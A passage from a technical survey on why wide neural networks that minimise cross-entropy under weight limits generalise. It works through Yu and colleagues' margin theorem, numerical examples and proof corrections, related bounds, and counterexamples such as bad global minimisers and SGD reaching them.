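The next step extends this from the training set to the distribution. Yu and colleagues clip the network's output at ±kc/2, so that no single example counts for too much, and look at the average clipped margin. On the training set this average is at least (kc/2)(1 − 2e^(2 − kc/2)). On the distribution it can be lower by at most twice the Rademacher complexity of the clipped networks, plus the small δ term. They bound the complexity by

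2(d + 1)(W + 1 + kc/2)(√(5 ln 4) + √(2 ln 2d)) / √N,

which grows in proportion to W. On its own, this is the usual objection to wide networks.

However, accuracy depends on the complexity relative to the margin. The clipped margin never exceeds kc/2, so its average divided by kc/2 cannot exceed the share of examples that the network classifies correctly. Dividing the complexity by kc/2 leaves a factor (W + 1 + kc/2)/(kc). Since k is about W/(W0 + 1), this factor tends to (W0 + 1)/c + 1/2 as W grows, which does not depend on W. A network ten times wider is ten times better at matching random signs, but it also has ten times the margin available, and the minimiser has to use that larger margin.

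Width then matters only through the share of small margins, 2e^(2 − kc/2), which shrinks exponentially with the number of copies k. In their final statement, Yu and colleagues replace this exponential with a simpler but much looser bound of order W0/(cW). By their proof, about (2/c)(2 + ln(2/ε)) copies are enough to push this part of the error below ε, so the required width grows with ln(1/ε), not 1/ε.

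### Why the weights need a limit

Both the margin and the complexity in that cancellation depend on the weight limit. Without the limit, the complexity is unbounded, and a single copy of f₀ with large enough output weights can reach any margin, so a large margin no longer requires width.

With the limit in place, a large margin requires many neurons pushing in the right direction. Memorising individual examples takes many neurons for a given margin, because a network that treats nearby points differently needs steep changes in its output, and each neuron can contribute only a limited slope. Yu and colleagues construct a network within the weight limits that produces any chosen outputs of size up to a on N random points, and its width is of order a·N⁵·d². Each of its neurons therefore contributes a margin of order 1/(N⁵d²), compared with c/(W0 + 1) per neuron in the stack of copies. Other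 ways to memorise may need fewer neurons. But the proof applies to any network whose loss is as low as the stack's, so once N is large enough, no such network can match the stack on the training set and still fail on the distribution.

The choice of loss matters for the same reason. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the margin grows, but a loss that reaches its minimum at a finite output does not favour the stack over a memorising solution in a wide network.

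### A worked example

Take inputs with two coordinates between 0 and 1. The label is −1 when x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.2 and +1 when x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.2, and nothing falls in between. The function

f₀(x) = 2σ(x₁ + x₂ − 0.2) − 1

equals −1 on the negative class and is at least 1 on the positive class. The output weight of 2 breaks the limit, so the network uses two identical neurons with output weight 1. This gives W0 = 2 and c = 1.

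With its constants, the final bound of Yu and colleagues for ReLU networks is

test error ≤ 8eW0/(cW) + 8d(1 + 4W0/c)(√5 + √2)√(ln 4d)/√N + 6√(ln(2/δ)/2N).

Here the width term is 43.5/W, which falls below 0.05 once W reaches about 870. The data term is 758/√N, which falls below 0.05 once N reaches about 2.3×10⁸. For δ = 0.05, the last term is then about 0.0005. So 870 neurons and 230 million examples guarantee a test error of about 10% on a task that a straight line solves. If we knew in advance that a straight line would work, the VC bound for lines would give the same guarantee with about 30,000 examples.

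These figures need two corrections. First, the printed proof drops a factor of 2. The inequality that extends the average margin to the distribution uses twice the Rademacher complexity, but the next line includes it only once. Restoring the factor quadruples the number of examples needed, to about 9.2×10⁸. Second, the proof's last simplifications make the bound looser than necessary. Without them, 12 copies (36 neurons) bring the width term to 0.037, and about 55 million examples keep the data term below 0.05, even with the factor of 2 restored.

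The table below uses this sharper version, with the factor restored, for N = 10⁸ and δ = 0.05. Its last column gives the VC bound on the gap between training and test error, again with V = p.

| Width W | Copies k | Parameters p | Guaranteed test error | VC bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 6 | 73 | 0.77 | 0.010 |
| 36 | 12 | 145 | 0.074 | 0.013 |
| 60 | 20 | 241 | 0.038 | 0.017 |
| 870 | 290 | 3,481 | 0.037 | 0.058 |
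| 1,000,000 | 333,333 | 4,000,001 | 0.037 | above 1 |
| 100,000,000 | 33,333,333 | 400,000,001 | 0.037 | above 1 |

The classical bound is better at small widths, but the new guarantee becomes better somewhere between 60 and 870 neurons. In the last row, where parameters outnumber examples four to one, only the new guarantee gives a meaningful bound. From 60 neurons onwards, extra width improves the new guarantee very little, because nearly all of the remaining error bound comes from the data term, which only more examples can reduce.

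At the size of MNIST, the theorem guarantees nothing about test accuracy. With d = 784 and N = 60,000, the data term is at least 265 even if W0/c is close to zero, and at least 41 before the last simplifications. Under the printed formula, the data term falls below 1 only with more than four billion images. This is mostly due to the factor of d. A neuron with 784 input weights, each as large as 1, can react strongly to many patterns, and the proof has to allow for all of them. The theorem shows that width need not weaken a guarantee, but it cannot guarantee the accuracy of a network of practical size.

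### Networks that only come close to the minimum

Training rarely reaches an exact minimum, so Yu and colleagues extend the theorem to networks whose training loss is at most q times the smallest possible loss. The width term becomes qW0/(cW), and the rest of the bound does not change. The sharper version of the proof again requires less extra width. The share of small margins becomes 2q·e^(2 − kc/2), so about (2 ln q)/c more copies offset the factor of q. In the worked example, a loss 100 times the minimum requires 63 neurons instead of 36.

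Yu and colleagues describe this condition as much easier to meet than exact minimisation, but it is still demanding in a wide network because the smallest possible loss is so small. At width 870 in the worked example, that loss is at most e^(−290), or about 10^(−126). A network trained to an average loss of 0.001, which most practitioners would consider a good fit, has a q of more than 10^120, so the bound is vacuous.

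The proof relies on margins that grow in proportion to W, but an average loss of 0.001 corresponds to margins of around 7, whatever the width. If the margins stay at 7, the complexity of the full set of allowed networks still grows with W, and the margins no longer offset that growth. The theorem therefore describes networks that minimise the loss almost completely. If training stops earlier, a useful bound would have to account for the weights that training reached, which may be far smaller than the limits allow.

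### Experiments on MNIST

Yu and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks on MNIST and clipped every weight back to the allowed range after each step of gradient descent. When they raised the width from 100 to 1,000 in steps of 100, test accuracy rose and then levelled off. They also trained networks of widths 200, 400 and 600 on between 10% and 100% of the training set. More data improved test accuracy at every width, but it helped the narrower networks less. A network of width 200 trained on all the images was about as accurate as one of width 400 trained on 40% of them.

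Accuracy rises and then levels off, which agrees with a bound that has separate width and data terms, since improving one term cannot make up for the other. But this is weak evidence for the theorem, because many other accounts of wide networks predict the same pattern. The bound is also vacuous at this scale, so the experiments cannot test its numerical values, and clipped gradient descent need not come close to a global minimum.

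### Deeper networks

For networks with more layers Yu and colleagues prove a much weaker result. Suppose a ReLU network with D0 layers of width W0 classifies the distribution with a margin above c, and let

K = 2^(D0+2) · W0^(D0−1) · d / c.

Then every minimiser of sufficient width W and depth D has, with probability 1 − δ, a test error of order

e^(−W^D/K) + K^d·√(ln(K/δ)/N).

Both width and depth still help, but the number of examples must now exceed K^(2d). For W0 = 2, D0 = 2, c = 1 and d = 784, K is 25,088 and K^d has about 3,450 digits.

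The proof shows that a network's output cannot change quickly relative to its margin, so the network gives the same label to a small cube around any training example with a large margin. It then divides the input space into K^d such cubes and requires training examples in every cube where inputs often fall. In high dimensions, this is close to requiring the training set to contain a near-copy of every test input. Yu and colleagues call the bound loose and leave open whether a bound polynomial in W0, D0 and c exists.

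### Earlier bounds based on margins and weight size

The idea that a large margin can compensate for a large network is older than this theorem. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) pointed out that counting parameters cannot explain why test error falls as hidden units are added, and researchers were looking for measures based on the size of the weights. Most of the measures they tried did not fall along with test error.

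In *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks*, Neyshabur, Li and colleagues (2018) looked for a bound on test error that falls as width grows. They trained two-layer ReLU networks with 8 to 32,768 neurons on CIFAR10, MNIST and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), using SGD without weight decay or dropout. On CIFAR10 and SVHN, a width of 128 was enough to fit the training set, but test error kept falling at much larger widths.

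They then found that in wider networks, each neuron moved less from its random starting weights and had smaller output weights, with both quantities falling faster than 1/√W as the width W grew. The hidden layer's overall distance from its starting weights therefore shrank with width, even though the overall size of its weights increased because the random starting values add up. This explains why several earlier bounds rise with width. Some count the starting weights as if training had learned them. Another adds up the distances moved by the individual neurons, and when all neurons move about equally far, that sum is √W times larger than the layer's overall distance.

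The bound that Neyshabur and colleagues prove is, up to constants and logarithms, the share of training examples with a margin below γ plus

‖V‖ · (‖U − U₀‖ + ‖U₀‖₂) · R / (γ√N) + √(W/N),

where V holds the output weights, U the hidden weights after training, U₀ the hidden weights at the start, and R is the typical length of an input. The norm ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries, and ‖U₀‖₂ is the largest factor by which U₀ can stretch a vector. The √(W/N) term was small in their experiments, and a second version of the bound removes it for very wide networks in exchange for a somewhat weaker main term.

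The bound from Neyshabur and colleagues was the only one in their comparison that kept falling with width when measured on trained networks, and it beat the VC bound for networks of more than 1,024 neurons. It was still far too large to guarantee anything, because the effective number of parameters it implied exceeded the number of training examples. The bound also describes a network only after training, and Neyshabur and colleagues leave open whether SGD reliably ends at networks with such small norms. The theorem of Yu and colleagues, by contrast, has conditions that can be stated from the task alone before training, but the network must then reach a loss close to the global minimum.

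### Penalising the weights instead of capping them

Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Regularization Matters*, come closest to the later theorem. They add λ times the squared length of the vector of all weights to the cross-entropy loss and study the global minimiser as λ goes to zero. To compare networks of different sizes, they use the normalised margin, the smallest margin on the training set after rescaling the weight vector to length 1.

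They prove that the minimiser's normalised margin approaches the largest that any network of that architecture can achieve. For a ReLU network without separate thresholds, multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of it. The loss therefore behaves roughly like

e^(−(size of weights)^a · (normalised margin)) + λ·(size of weights)²,

where a is the number of layers. When λ is tiny the weights can become large, and a large multiplier makes the smallest margin dominate the loss, so the cheapest way to lower the loss is to raise that margin.

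Combining this with a known complexity bound, Wei and colleagues bound the test error of two-layer networks by a term of order R/(γ*√N), where γ* is the largest normalised margin and R now stands for the length of the longest input. Width does not appear in the formula, and γ* cannot fall as the network gets wider, because every narrower network is a special case of the wider one. The guarantee therefore stays the same or improves with each added neuron. Wei and colleagues contrast this with a linear model on a fixed list of features, where each added feature makes the input vectors longer and can weaken the bound.

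Copying a network has a different effect on this scale. If k copies of a two-layer network each have their weights divided by √k, the combined network computes the same function as the original and has a weight vector of the same length, so the normalised margin and the complexity stay the same. Under the weight cap of Yu and colleagues, copying multiplies both by k. The ratio of margin to complexity is the same in the two accounts, but they differ in how the loss comes to focus on the smallest margins. Wei and colleagues let the penalty shrink towards zero, so the weights can grow. Under a cap the weights cannot grow, so extra neurons make the outputs larger instead. The later theorem has a width term because a narrow capped network cannot make its outputs large enough for cross-entropy to behave like a margin maximiser.

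If the threshold in the worked example is written as a third input that always equals 1, the small network has a normalised margin of about 0.13. Wei and colleagues' error bound is then about 9.4/√N, leaving out a constant that they do not specify. Yu and colleagues' data term, without its constants, is 8.7/√N. The two results are nearly the same in two dimensions. The 2025 theorem is mainly useful because it needs no penalty and gives an explicit finite width.

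Wei and colleagues tested the prediction with weak penalties. On synthetic data with 20 inputs, labelled by a network of 10 neurons, they trained networks of 16 to 1,024 neurons, with 20 runs at each width. On MNIST they trained networks of 64 to 32,768 neurons, with one run at each width. Test error fell and the normalised margin rose as width increased on both datasets, though the MNIST results were noisier. This correlation does not prove that the larger margin caused the better accuracy.

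They also prove that the penalty helps on a task where the label depends only on the first two of d coordinates. The label is +1 when these are (1, 0) or (−1, 0) and −1 when they are (0, 1) or (0, −1). The other d − 2 coordinates are random signs. Four neurons can solve this task, and with a small enough penalty, the minimiser at any width of four or more has a test error of order √(d/N), where N is the number of training examples. A number of examples proportional to d is therefore enough. A network in the kernel regime, whose features stay fixed, still misclassifies a constant share of test inputs with as many as d² training examples, even if it is infinitely wide. It cannot concentrate on the two coordinates that matter, so it fits the training set partly with the random ones. Width alone is therefore not enough for a good margin, because the network must also be free to change its features.

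### Regression with a penalty on the weights

A margin argument suits classification with clean labels because a prediction is correct whenever the output is on the right side of zero. When the task is to predict a number from noisy measurements, a minimiser that fits every measurement also fits the noise, and there is no margin that makes small errors harmless. Guarantees for global minimisers in this setting usually rely on a penalty.

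Liu, Dadi and Cevher (2024), in *Learning with Norm Constrained, Over-parameterized, Two-layer Neural Networks*, study networks whose output is an average over W neurons. They multiply the size of each neuron's output weight by the sum of the sizes of its input weights, and average these products over the neurons to get the path norm. They then minimise the squared error plus λ times this norm. The class of networks with path norm at most R has complexity at most R√(8 ln d/N) at any width, where d is the number of inputs and N is the number of training examples. With R = 1 and d = 784, about 21,000 examples bring this bound below 0.05.

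That is much better than the complexity in the theorem of Yu and colleagues, which caps each weight separately. With every weight between −1 and 1, a single neuron can have a path norm of up to d + 1, counting its threshold. For MNIST-sized inputs, that is hundreds of times larger than 1, and their bound has to cover such networks.

Liu and colleagues assume that the true function is one that two-layer networks can approximate with a path norm of at most R. For d of at least 5, they prove that a global minimiser, with its outputs clipped to a reasonable range, has an excess squared error of order

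λ + R²/W + R²d²·N^(−(d+2)/(2d+2)),

apart from a logarithmic factor and a term for the clipping. The label noise may be unbounded, as Gaussian noise is. Width appears only in R²/W, where more neurons make it easier to approximate the true function, and nothing grows with W. In the theorem of Yu and colleagues the corresponding term also falls as 1/W, but there the small network already solves the task and the extra neurons serve to enlarge the margin.

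The bound of Liu and colleagues falls slightly faster than 1/√N as N grows, though its rate approaches 1/√N as d grows. For kernel methods, the error on the same class of functions can fall no faster than about N^(−1/d). At d = 784 and N = 60,000 that factor is 0.986, so a kernel method would have learned almost nothing. But the bound of Liu and colleagues is also vacuous at that size, because its factor of d² brings it to roughly 2,500R². Other analyses reach a slightly faster rate, with an exponent of (d+3)/(2d+3), but Liu and colleagues point out that nobody has worked out how the constant there depends on d, and it might grow exponentially.

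Finding the global minimiser is a separate problem. When the network has more than N + 1 neurons, Liu and colleagues rewrite the training problem as a convex one, in which every local minimum is global. The number of variables then grows roughly as (N/r)^r, where r is the rank of the data (the number of independent directions), so the method is practical only when r is small. They compared the resulting network with a kernel method on a small medical dataset with 30 features and 40 to 300 training examples. The penalised network had a much lower test error, and the kernel method improved only slightly with more data. On synthetic data with three inputs, the two methods improved at about the same rate. Liu and colleagues describe the solver as inefficient and unstable, and they do not claim that it beats SGD.

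## What goes wrong when the guarantee's conditions are dropped?

Yu and colleagues prove a guarantee for wide networks that covers every minimiser of the training loss, but it assumes enough training examples, cross-entropy loss and weights between −1 and 1. Counterexamples show what can go wrong without each assumption. They work even when all the labels are correct, because a network can fit correct labels perfectly and still fail on new data.

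### Too few examples

Extra width cannot make up for too little data. Yu and colleagues prove that, for any input dimension d and widths W0 and W, there is a task that some network of width W0 solves perfectly, but training a network of width W on it can fail unless the number of training examples N is close to V, the VC dimension of networks of width W0. For ReLU networks, V is at least of order d·W0, roughly the number of parameters in the small network. With d = 784 and W0 = 10, that is about 7,800 examples, regardless of W.

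To build such a task, take V points that networks of width W0 can label in every possible way, make each point equally likely, and choose the labels by coin flips. Some network of width W0 matches the labels, whatever they are. But the training labels carry no information about points outside the training set. A fresh input is missing from that set with probability (1 − 1/V)^N, and any prediction for it is wrong half the time. The average error is therefore at least about ½e^(−N/V), which is 30% for N = V/2, 18% for N = V and 2.5% for N = 3V. At least one labelling must have an error at least as high as this average.

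This argument applies to every learning method, whatever the loss, width or training algorithm. Yu and colleagues state that when N ≤ V(1 − 4ε − δ), some minimiser has an error above ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Their proof shows only that this happens with probability above δ. The stronger statement does hold for large V, because when thousands of unseen points are labelled by coin flips, any fixed prediction gets close to half of them wrong.

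The guarantee requires far more examples than this lower limit, and the number it requires grows as (d·W0/c)². For d = 784, W0 = 10 and c = 1, it requires about 61 million examples even without its constants, while the lower limit is 7,800. The larger number is not an estimate of how many examples learning actually takes.

Yu and colleagues also prove a much weaker limit that holds for every task, not just the worst one. Suppose several neurons are active on exactly the same training inputs and have output weights of the same sign. Giving them all the same averaged weights doesn't change the network's output on any training example, so a minimiser remains a minimiser. A flat boundary can split N points in d dimensions in at most (eN/(d+1))^(d+1) ways (for N > d + 1), so the merged network has at most twice that many different neurons. The factor of two accounts for the two possible signs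 of the output weights, which the printed proof overlooks. However wide the merged network is, it classifies no better than a narrow one, so if no narrow network can do well on the task, neither can this minimiser. But the limit is very loose. In two dimensions, for a task that no network of 1,000 neurons can do well on, it implies only that eight examples are too few.

### Labels that alternate along a line

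How much data and width a task needs also depends on the activation function. Yu and colleagues show this with d points on the diagonal of the d-dimensional cube. Every coordinate of the i-th point equals i/d, and its label is +1 if i is odd and −1 if i is even.

Along the diagonal, a ReLU neuron's output is a line with one bend, so a network of W neurons has at most W bends and crosses zero at most W + 1 times. Alternating labels need d − 1 crossings, so the network needs at least d − 2 neurons (Yu and colleagues prove a lower bound of d/2). A sizeable margin requires far more neurons. With weights of at most 1, a neuron that bends near the i-th point can change the slope by only about 1/i per step, and a margin of c at every point takes at least 2c(d − 1)(d − 2) neurons. For d = 100, correct labels take at least 98 neurons, while a margin of 1 takes at least 19,404.

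A small training set also doesn't guarantee good test accuracy for a ReLU network. However wide the network is, merging neurons that bend between the same two neighbouring training points leaves a minimiser with fewer than 4N bends. This minimiser's accuracy is at most 0.5 + 2N/d, which is 60% when d = 1,000 and N = 50.

With the activation sin(πz), one neuron can label every point correctly. If its input weights are all 1 and its threshold is −0.5, it outputs sin(π(i − 0.5)), which is +1 for odd i and −1 for even i. No neuron can add more than 1 to any margin, and cross-entropy falls when a margin grows, so in a minimiser every neuron must output exactly the right label on every training example. A sine wave of the wrong frequency can do this on some evenly spaced points, but not once the training set contains two pairs of points whose distances, counted in steps, have no common factor.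 By the formula of Yu and colleagues, a training set of 22 examples has at least a 95% chance of containing such pairs, whether d is a thousand or a million. When it does, every minimiser of width two or more labels all d points correctly.

A less artificial case is modular addition, where the network must add m whole numbers and give the remainder after division by q. Huang and Li (2025) prove in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* that two sine neurons are enough for any fixed m, while a ReLU network without thresholds needs at least (m − q)/(q + 2) neurons, which is 83 for m = 1000 and q = 10. In their experiments, sine networks generalised better than ReLU networks of the same size, whether the networks were small or over-parameterised.

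An activation that makes a task easy to express does not guarantee generalisation. Huang and Li point out that a single sine neuron with unlimited frequency has infinite VC dimension on the whole numbers, so there are arbitrarily large sets of whole numbers that it can fit with any labels. In the alternating example, the minimisers generalise because the limit on output weights and the cross-entropy loss together force every neuron to output exactly +1 or −1 on the training points.

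### A loss that reaches its minimum

Unlike cross-entropy, squared error, (f(x) − y)², reaches its minimum of zero at a finite output, the label. For any loss that has a minimum at a finite output, Yu and colleagues construct a task where, for every N, a wide enough network has a global minimiser that is no better than guessing, with probability 0.99 over the training set.

In their task the label depends only on the first coordinate. It is +1 when x₁ ≥ 0.6 and −1 when x₁ ≤ 0.4, no input falls in between, and the other coordinates are uniformly random. Now build a network that ignores x₁:

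1. Delete x₁ from every training input. The N inputs still differ in their other coordinates.
2. Find a direction along which the N inputs land at N different positions.
3. At each position, add a narrow spike made of ReLU neurons, with its height chosen so that the output there equals the label.

The loss is now as low as possible on every training example, so the network is a global minimiser. But two inputs that differ only in x₁ always get the same output, even when their labels are opposite. The network therefore classifies exactly half the distribution correctly.

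This is the same memorising network as before, with width of order N⁵d², about 10¹² for N = 100 and d = 10. It is harmless under cross-entropy because copies of the one-neuron network σ(x₁) − 0.5 reach a margin of 5 × 10¹⁰ at that width, whereas the spikes reach a margin of order 1. Under squared error, a network that uses x₁ to output exactly ±1 and the network of spikes both have zero loss, so minimising the loss does not favour either one.

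The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every minimiser under squared error with a number of examples that does not depend on the width. It does not show that training would find the spikes. x₁ is the only coordinate correlated with the label, so the first steps of gradient descent should mostly pick up x₁.

Yu and colleagues prove a similar result for losses that fall at a steady or increasing rate as the margin grows, such as −y·f(x). Suppose the data are two equally likely points, the zero vector with label −1 and the all-ones vector with label +1. The network that makes every weight as large and positive as possible has a margin of W(d + 1) + 1 on the positive point and −(W + 1) on the negative one. Its total loss under −y·f(x) is −Wd, the lowest possible, even though it misclassifies the negative point. Cross-entropy avoids this because it falls more slowly as a margin grows,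 so correcting the misclassified point lowers the total loss more than further increasing the margin on the other point.

Squared error can still come with a guarantee if the limit on the weights is different. Yang and Zhou (2023), in *Nonparametric Regression Using Over-parameterized Shallow ReLU Neural Networks*, limit the total weight to M, which does not grow with width. The total weight is the sum over neurons of the absolute output weight times the length of the input weight vector. If a network within this limit, even an infinitely wide one, can represent the true function, then every minimiser of the squared error, with its outputs clipped, has an error of order N^(−(d+3)/(2d+3)) up to a logarithmic factor. This holds at any width above order N^(d/(2d+3)).

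The x₁ task shows why this works. The function 10σ(x₁ − 0.4) − 10σ(x₁ − 0.6) − 1 outputs the right label everywhere, and its total weight is about 23 however wide the network is. A network that ignores x₁ has to match N labels that are effectively random given the inputs it uses. Since the Rademacher complexity of networks with total weight M is at most of order M/√N, matching those labels takes a total weight of order √N or more, which exceeds the limit when there are enough examples. When the limit applies to each weight separately, the total can grow in proportion to W, so a wide enough network can fit the spikes without exceeding the limit.

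### Good and bad minimisers of the same loss

Without any limit on the weights, far fewer neurons are enough for a bad minimiser to exist. *Global Minima of DNNs* (Mücke and Steinwart, 2019) studies ReLU networks with two hidden layers of at least 4dN and 2N neurons, trained with squared error or hinge loss (which is zero once the margin reaches 1). The paper starts from a classical method that divides the input space into small cubes and predicts the average label in each. The error of this method approaches the best possible as the data grow. A tiny correction around each training point then makes the network fit the training set exactly. The same correction works when the network starts from the opposite of the averages, but its error then approaches the worst possible. Both networks fit the training set, so distinguishing them requires held-out data.

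Lin, Wang and Zhou (2021), in *Generalization Performance of Empirical Risk Minimization on Over-parameterized Deep ReLU Nets*, extend this to deeper networks and a wider range of tasks. Their method starts from any small network g that generalises well, which they call the teacher, and builds a larger student network that computes approximately

f(x) = Σ yᵢ·Bᵢ(x) + g(x)·(1 − Σ Bᵢ(x)).

Here Bᵢ is a bump that equals 1 at the i-th training input and 0 outside a cube of side 3τ around it. The bumps do not overlap, so the student outputs the training label at each training input and follows the teacher outside the cubes. Shrinking τ brings the student arbitrarily close to the teacher, provided the inputs are spread out enough that small cubes have little probability, as under a uniform distribution. With 1,000 random examples in a square of side 2 and τ = 0.0001, the cubes cover about 0.002%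 of the area. The student's width grows by about N neurons, and its depth by the logarithm of the accuracy wanted.

The student has the same error rate as the teacher. For a target function with r derivatives, Lin and colleagues obtain the best possible rate, N^(−2r/(2r+d)) up to a logarithm, from a network that also fits every training example. They prove that these networks have minimisers with high test error by replacing the teacher with the zero function. Both proofs work because the training loss depends only on the output at the N training points, where the bumps make the network fit the data.

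One test of both kinds of solution used a dataset of white wines, where the task is to predict a quality score from 0 to 10 from 11 measurements. A network with four hidden layers of 2,000 neurons, trained with Adam, had zero training error and a typical test error of 0.668 points, slightly better than the 0.696 of the best standard method tested. A network built from bumps alone also had zero training error, but its test error was 5.931, about the size of the scores themselves, because it outputs zero for almost every new wine.

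Existence theorems of this kind don't show how common the good minimisers are. In one high-dimensional model with a fixed signal-to-noise ratio, *How abundant are good interpolators?* (2026) finds them exceedingly rare. The theorems also give no way to find a good minimiser, since constructing the student requires already having a good teacher.

### Bad solutions that SGD reaches

The bad networks described so far were built by hand. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, made SGD find bad solutions by changing only where it started. They copied each training image several times, blanked out some pixels at random in each copy, and gave every copy a random label. They trained a network from an ordinary random start until it had memorised these labels, then used its final weights as the starting point for training on the correct labels.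 They tested this with four architectures on four image datasets, running each set-up five times.

Nearly all the networks reached 100% training accuracy on the correct labels, whether they started from random weights or from weights that had memorised random labels. On CIFAR10, ResNet18 had a test accuracy of 84.8% from the random start but only 56.0% from the memorised one. On CIFAR100, some networks lost up to 40%. Relative to the size of the weights, training moved ResNet18 by about 0.95 from the random start, but a move of only 0.21 was enough to fit the correct labels from the memorised one.

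Plain SGD was essential to this result. Adding standard training techniques repaired most of the damage, as these test accuracies for ResNet18 on CIFAR10 show:

| Added to plain SGD | Random start | Memorised start |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.8 | 56.0 |
| Weight decay | 87.4 | 83.2 |
| Data augmentation | 93.4 | 89.4 |
| Momentum | 89.2 | 89.0 |
| Augmentation and weight decay | 94.7 | 94.2 |
| All three | 95.3 | 95.3 |

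Liu and colleagues conclude that explicit regularisation matters far more for generalisation than researchers had thought. Weight decay and augmentation change the loss, so a network that fits the original images perfectly may no longer be close to a minimum. Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, leaves the loss unchanged, yet on its own it narrowed the gap to 0.2 points. At least part of the improvement must therefore come from the path that training takes. Liu and colleagues used standard learning rates, and note that unusually large ones might also let plain SGD escape. They leave the exact mechanism open.

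The experiment shows that SGD's implicit bias is too weak to give good test accuracy from every starting point. It does not suggest that ordinary training is at risk, because people don't normally start by memorising random labels.

This result also doesn't contradict the theorem of Yu and colleagues. The networks had no cap on their weights, and classifying every training example correctly is a much weaker condition than bringing cross-entropy close to its lowest possible value. The bad networks also had larger weights than the good ones and misclassified images after smaller changes. Both differences suggest a small margin relative to the size of the weights, and the reasoning in the proof would lead us to expect poor test accuracy in that case.

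### Which conditions do the work

Some conditions are there for convenience. If every weight may be as large as B instead of 1, the margins and the complexity both grow by a factor of B², so their ratio stays the same. Cross-entropy is also partly a technical choice. The proof still works for a loss that falls only as fast as 1/margin, although the error bound then shrinks like N^(−1/4) instead of N^(−1/2). The loss does need to keep falling as the margin grows, with diminishing returns. Yang and Zhou show that this condition can also be dropped if the total weight has a fixed limit.

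The proof depends on the gap between the classes. Suppose the label is the sign of x₁ − 0.5 and the inputs fill the whole cube. Some inputs then lie arbitrarily close to the boundary, where a continuous function that classifies correctly must be close to zero, so no network has a single positive margin that holds for every input. Stacking k copies of a good small network reduces the average loss over the distribution only at a rate of about 1/k, rather than exponentially. The proof can no longer show that few examples have small margins, and Yu and colleagues exclude this case.

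Every learning method needs data. A guarantee that covers every minimiser also needs some limit on the size of the weights, because without one a network can fit the training set with bumps and output anything elsewhere. Ordinary training imposes no such limit and stops far above the lowest possible loss, so the accuracy of most networks in use depends on which solution the algorithm reaches from its starting point.

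## Why can a narrow network miss a good solution that it is able to represent?

Training does not always find an accurate classifier, even when the network is wide enough to represent one and there is plenty of data. Either an inaccurate network may have a lower training loss than the accurate one, so that even perfect minimisation gives a bad classifier, or the accurate network may have the lowest loss but gradient descent stops somewhere else. Better optimisation fixes only the second problem, but extra neurons help with both, through different mechanisms.

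### When the inaccurate network has the lower loss

Yu and colleagues prove that the first problem can occur, using a task with two large groups of inputs and a few outliers. The two groups have opposite labels, lie very close together and each make up 49.5% of the data. The outliers make up the remaining 1% and lie far from both groups. They are correctly labelled and also appear in new data.

With four input coordinates, only their sum S matters. One group has S = 2 + h and label +1, the other has S = 2 − h and label −1, and the outliers have S = 4 − h and label −1. The proof needs a small gap, with h at most about 0.0017. All weights lie between −1 and 1, and the network has a single neuron. For h = 0.0017, these are the outputs of three such networks:

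| Network | Upper group (+1) | Lower group (−1) | Outliers (−1) | Accuracy | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 0.6931 |
| h/4 − σ(1 − S/2) | 0.0004 | −0.0004 | 0.0004 | 99% | 0.6929 |
| 0.995 − σ(S − 1) | −0.0067 | −0.0033 | −2.003 | 50.5% | 0.6883 |

The last network labels every input −1, yet it has the lowest loss of the three. Because the weights are limited, a neuron's output can change by at most 2h between an input in one group and its neighbour in the other, so separating the groups can lower their average loss only from 0.6931 to about 0.6923. The outliers are far enough away for the neuron to give each a margin of 2, which cuts their loss from 0.693 to 0.127. Although outliers are only 1% of the data, fitting them lowers the average loss almost seven times as much as separating the groups could.

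One neuron cannot classify both groups correctly and also label an outlier correctly. Its output only rises or only falls along any straight line, but a line from the lower group through the upper group to an outlier needs outputs that are negative, then positive, then negative. Yu and colleagues use this to show that any neuron that labels even one outlier correctly has an accuracy below 60%. With h = 0.0017, their argument lowers this limit to about 51%. The two example neurons in their proof do not work as written (one has a threshold outside the allowed range), but others within the limits do, so the conclusion stands.

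More data does not help, because a larger sample only brings the training loss closer to the expected loss, which is lowest for the poor classifier. The result holds for every N above order d²·ln(d/δ). Yu and colleagues add that the 99% can be any figure below 100% and the 60% any figure above 50%, so the lost accuracy can be close to 50 percentage points.

The example depends on the limit on the weights. Without it, a single steep neuron could separate the groups confidently and reach an average loss of about 0.05 and 99% accuracy, while the loss of a neuron that got the outliers right would stay near 0.69. But weight decay and early stopping also keep weights small, so a milder form of the conflict is plausible in practice.

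Extra neurons remove the conflict because cross-entropy falls more and more slowly as a margin grows. The neuron −σ(S/(2 + h) − 1) outputs 0 on both groups and about −1 on the outliers. The first five neurons of this kind lower the average loss by 0.0038, 0.0019, 0.0008, 0.0003 and 0.0001 respectively. A neuron that separates the groups, like the one in the middle row of the table, lowers the loss by about 0.0002. If only these two kinds are used, the fifth neuron therefore lowers the loss more by separating the groups. A network with four neurons for the outliers and one for the groups classifies every input correctly. This fits the corollary that, with enough width and data, the loss minimiser is nearly as accurate as the best network of the same width.

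### Rules and exceptions in the same weights

Many real tasks combine a rule with exceptions that follow no pattern. Most English verbs add "-ed" in the past tense, but "go" becomes "went". In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (*Physical Review X*, November 2026), Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová calculate how much capacity a model needs to learn the rule and memorize the exceptions.

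In the model, inputs are random Gaussian vectors with d coordinates. A share 1 − ε of the training labels follows a rule, the sign of a fixed weighted sum of the coordinates. The remaining labels, called facts, are set by fair coin flips. The learner is not told which labels are facts, and they look exactly like label noise. But a good model must return the assigned label for every fact as well as apply the rule to new inputs.

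The simplest learner is a linear classifier with d weights, trained with the hinge loss and a vanishingly small penalty. It can fit all N training labels only up to a certain number of examples per weight:

| Share of facts ε | Most examples per weight |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2 |
| 10% | 3.8 |
| 1% | 8.5 |

Labels that follow the rule are easier to store than random ones because one weight vector accounts for all of them. But a classifier that fits every label may still have learned the rule poorly, because the same d weights have to align with the rule and also fit the facts. If the weights matched the rule exactly, the classifier would get half of the facts wrong. Farné and colleagues find that no strength of penalty gives a linear classifier reasonably low error on both the rule and the facts.

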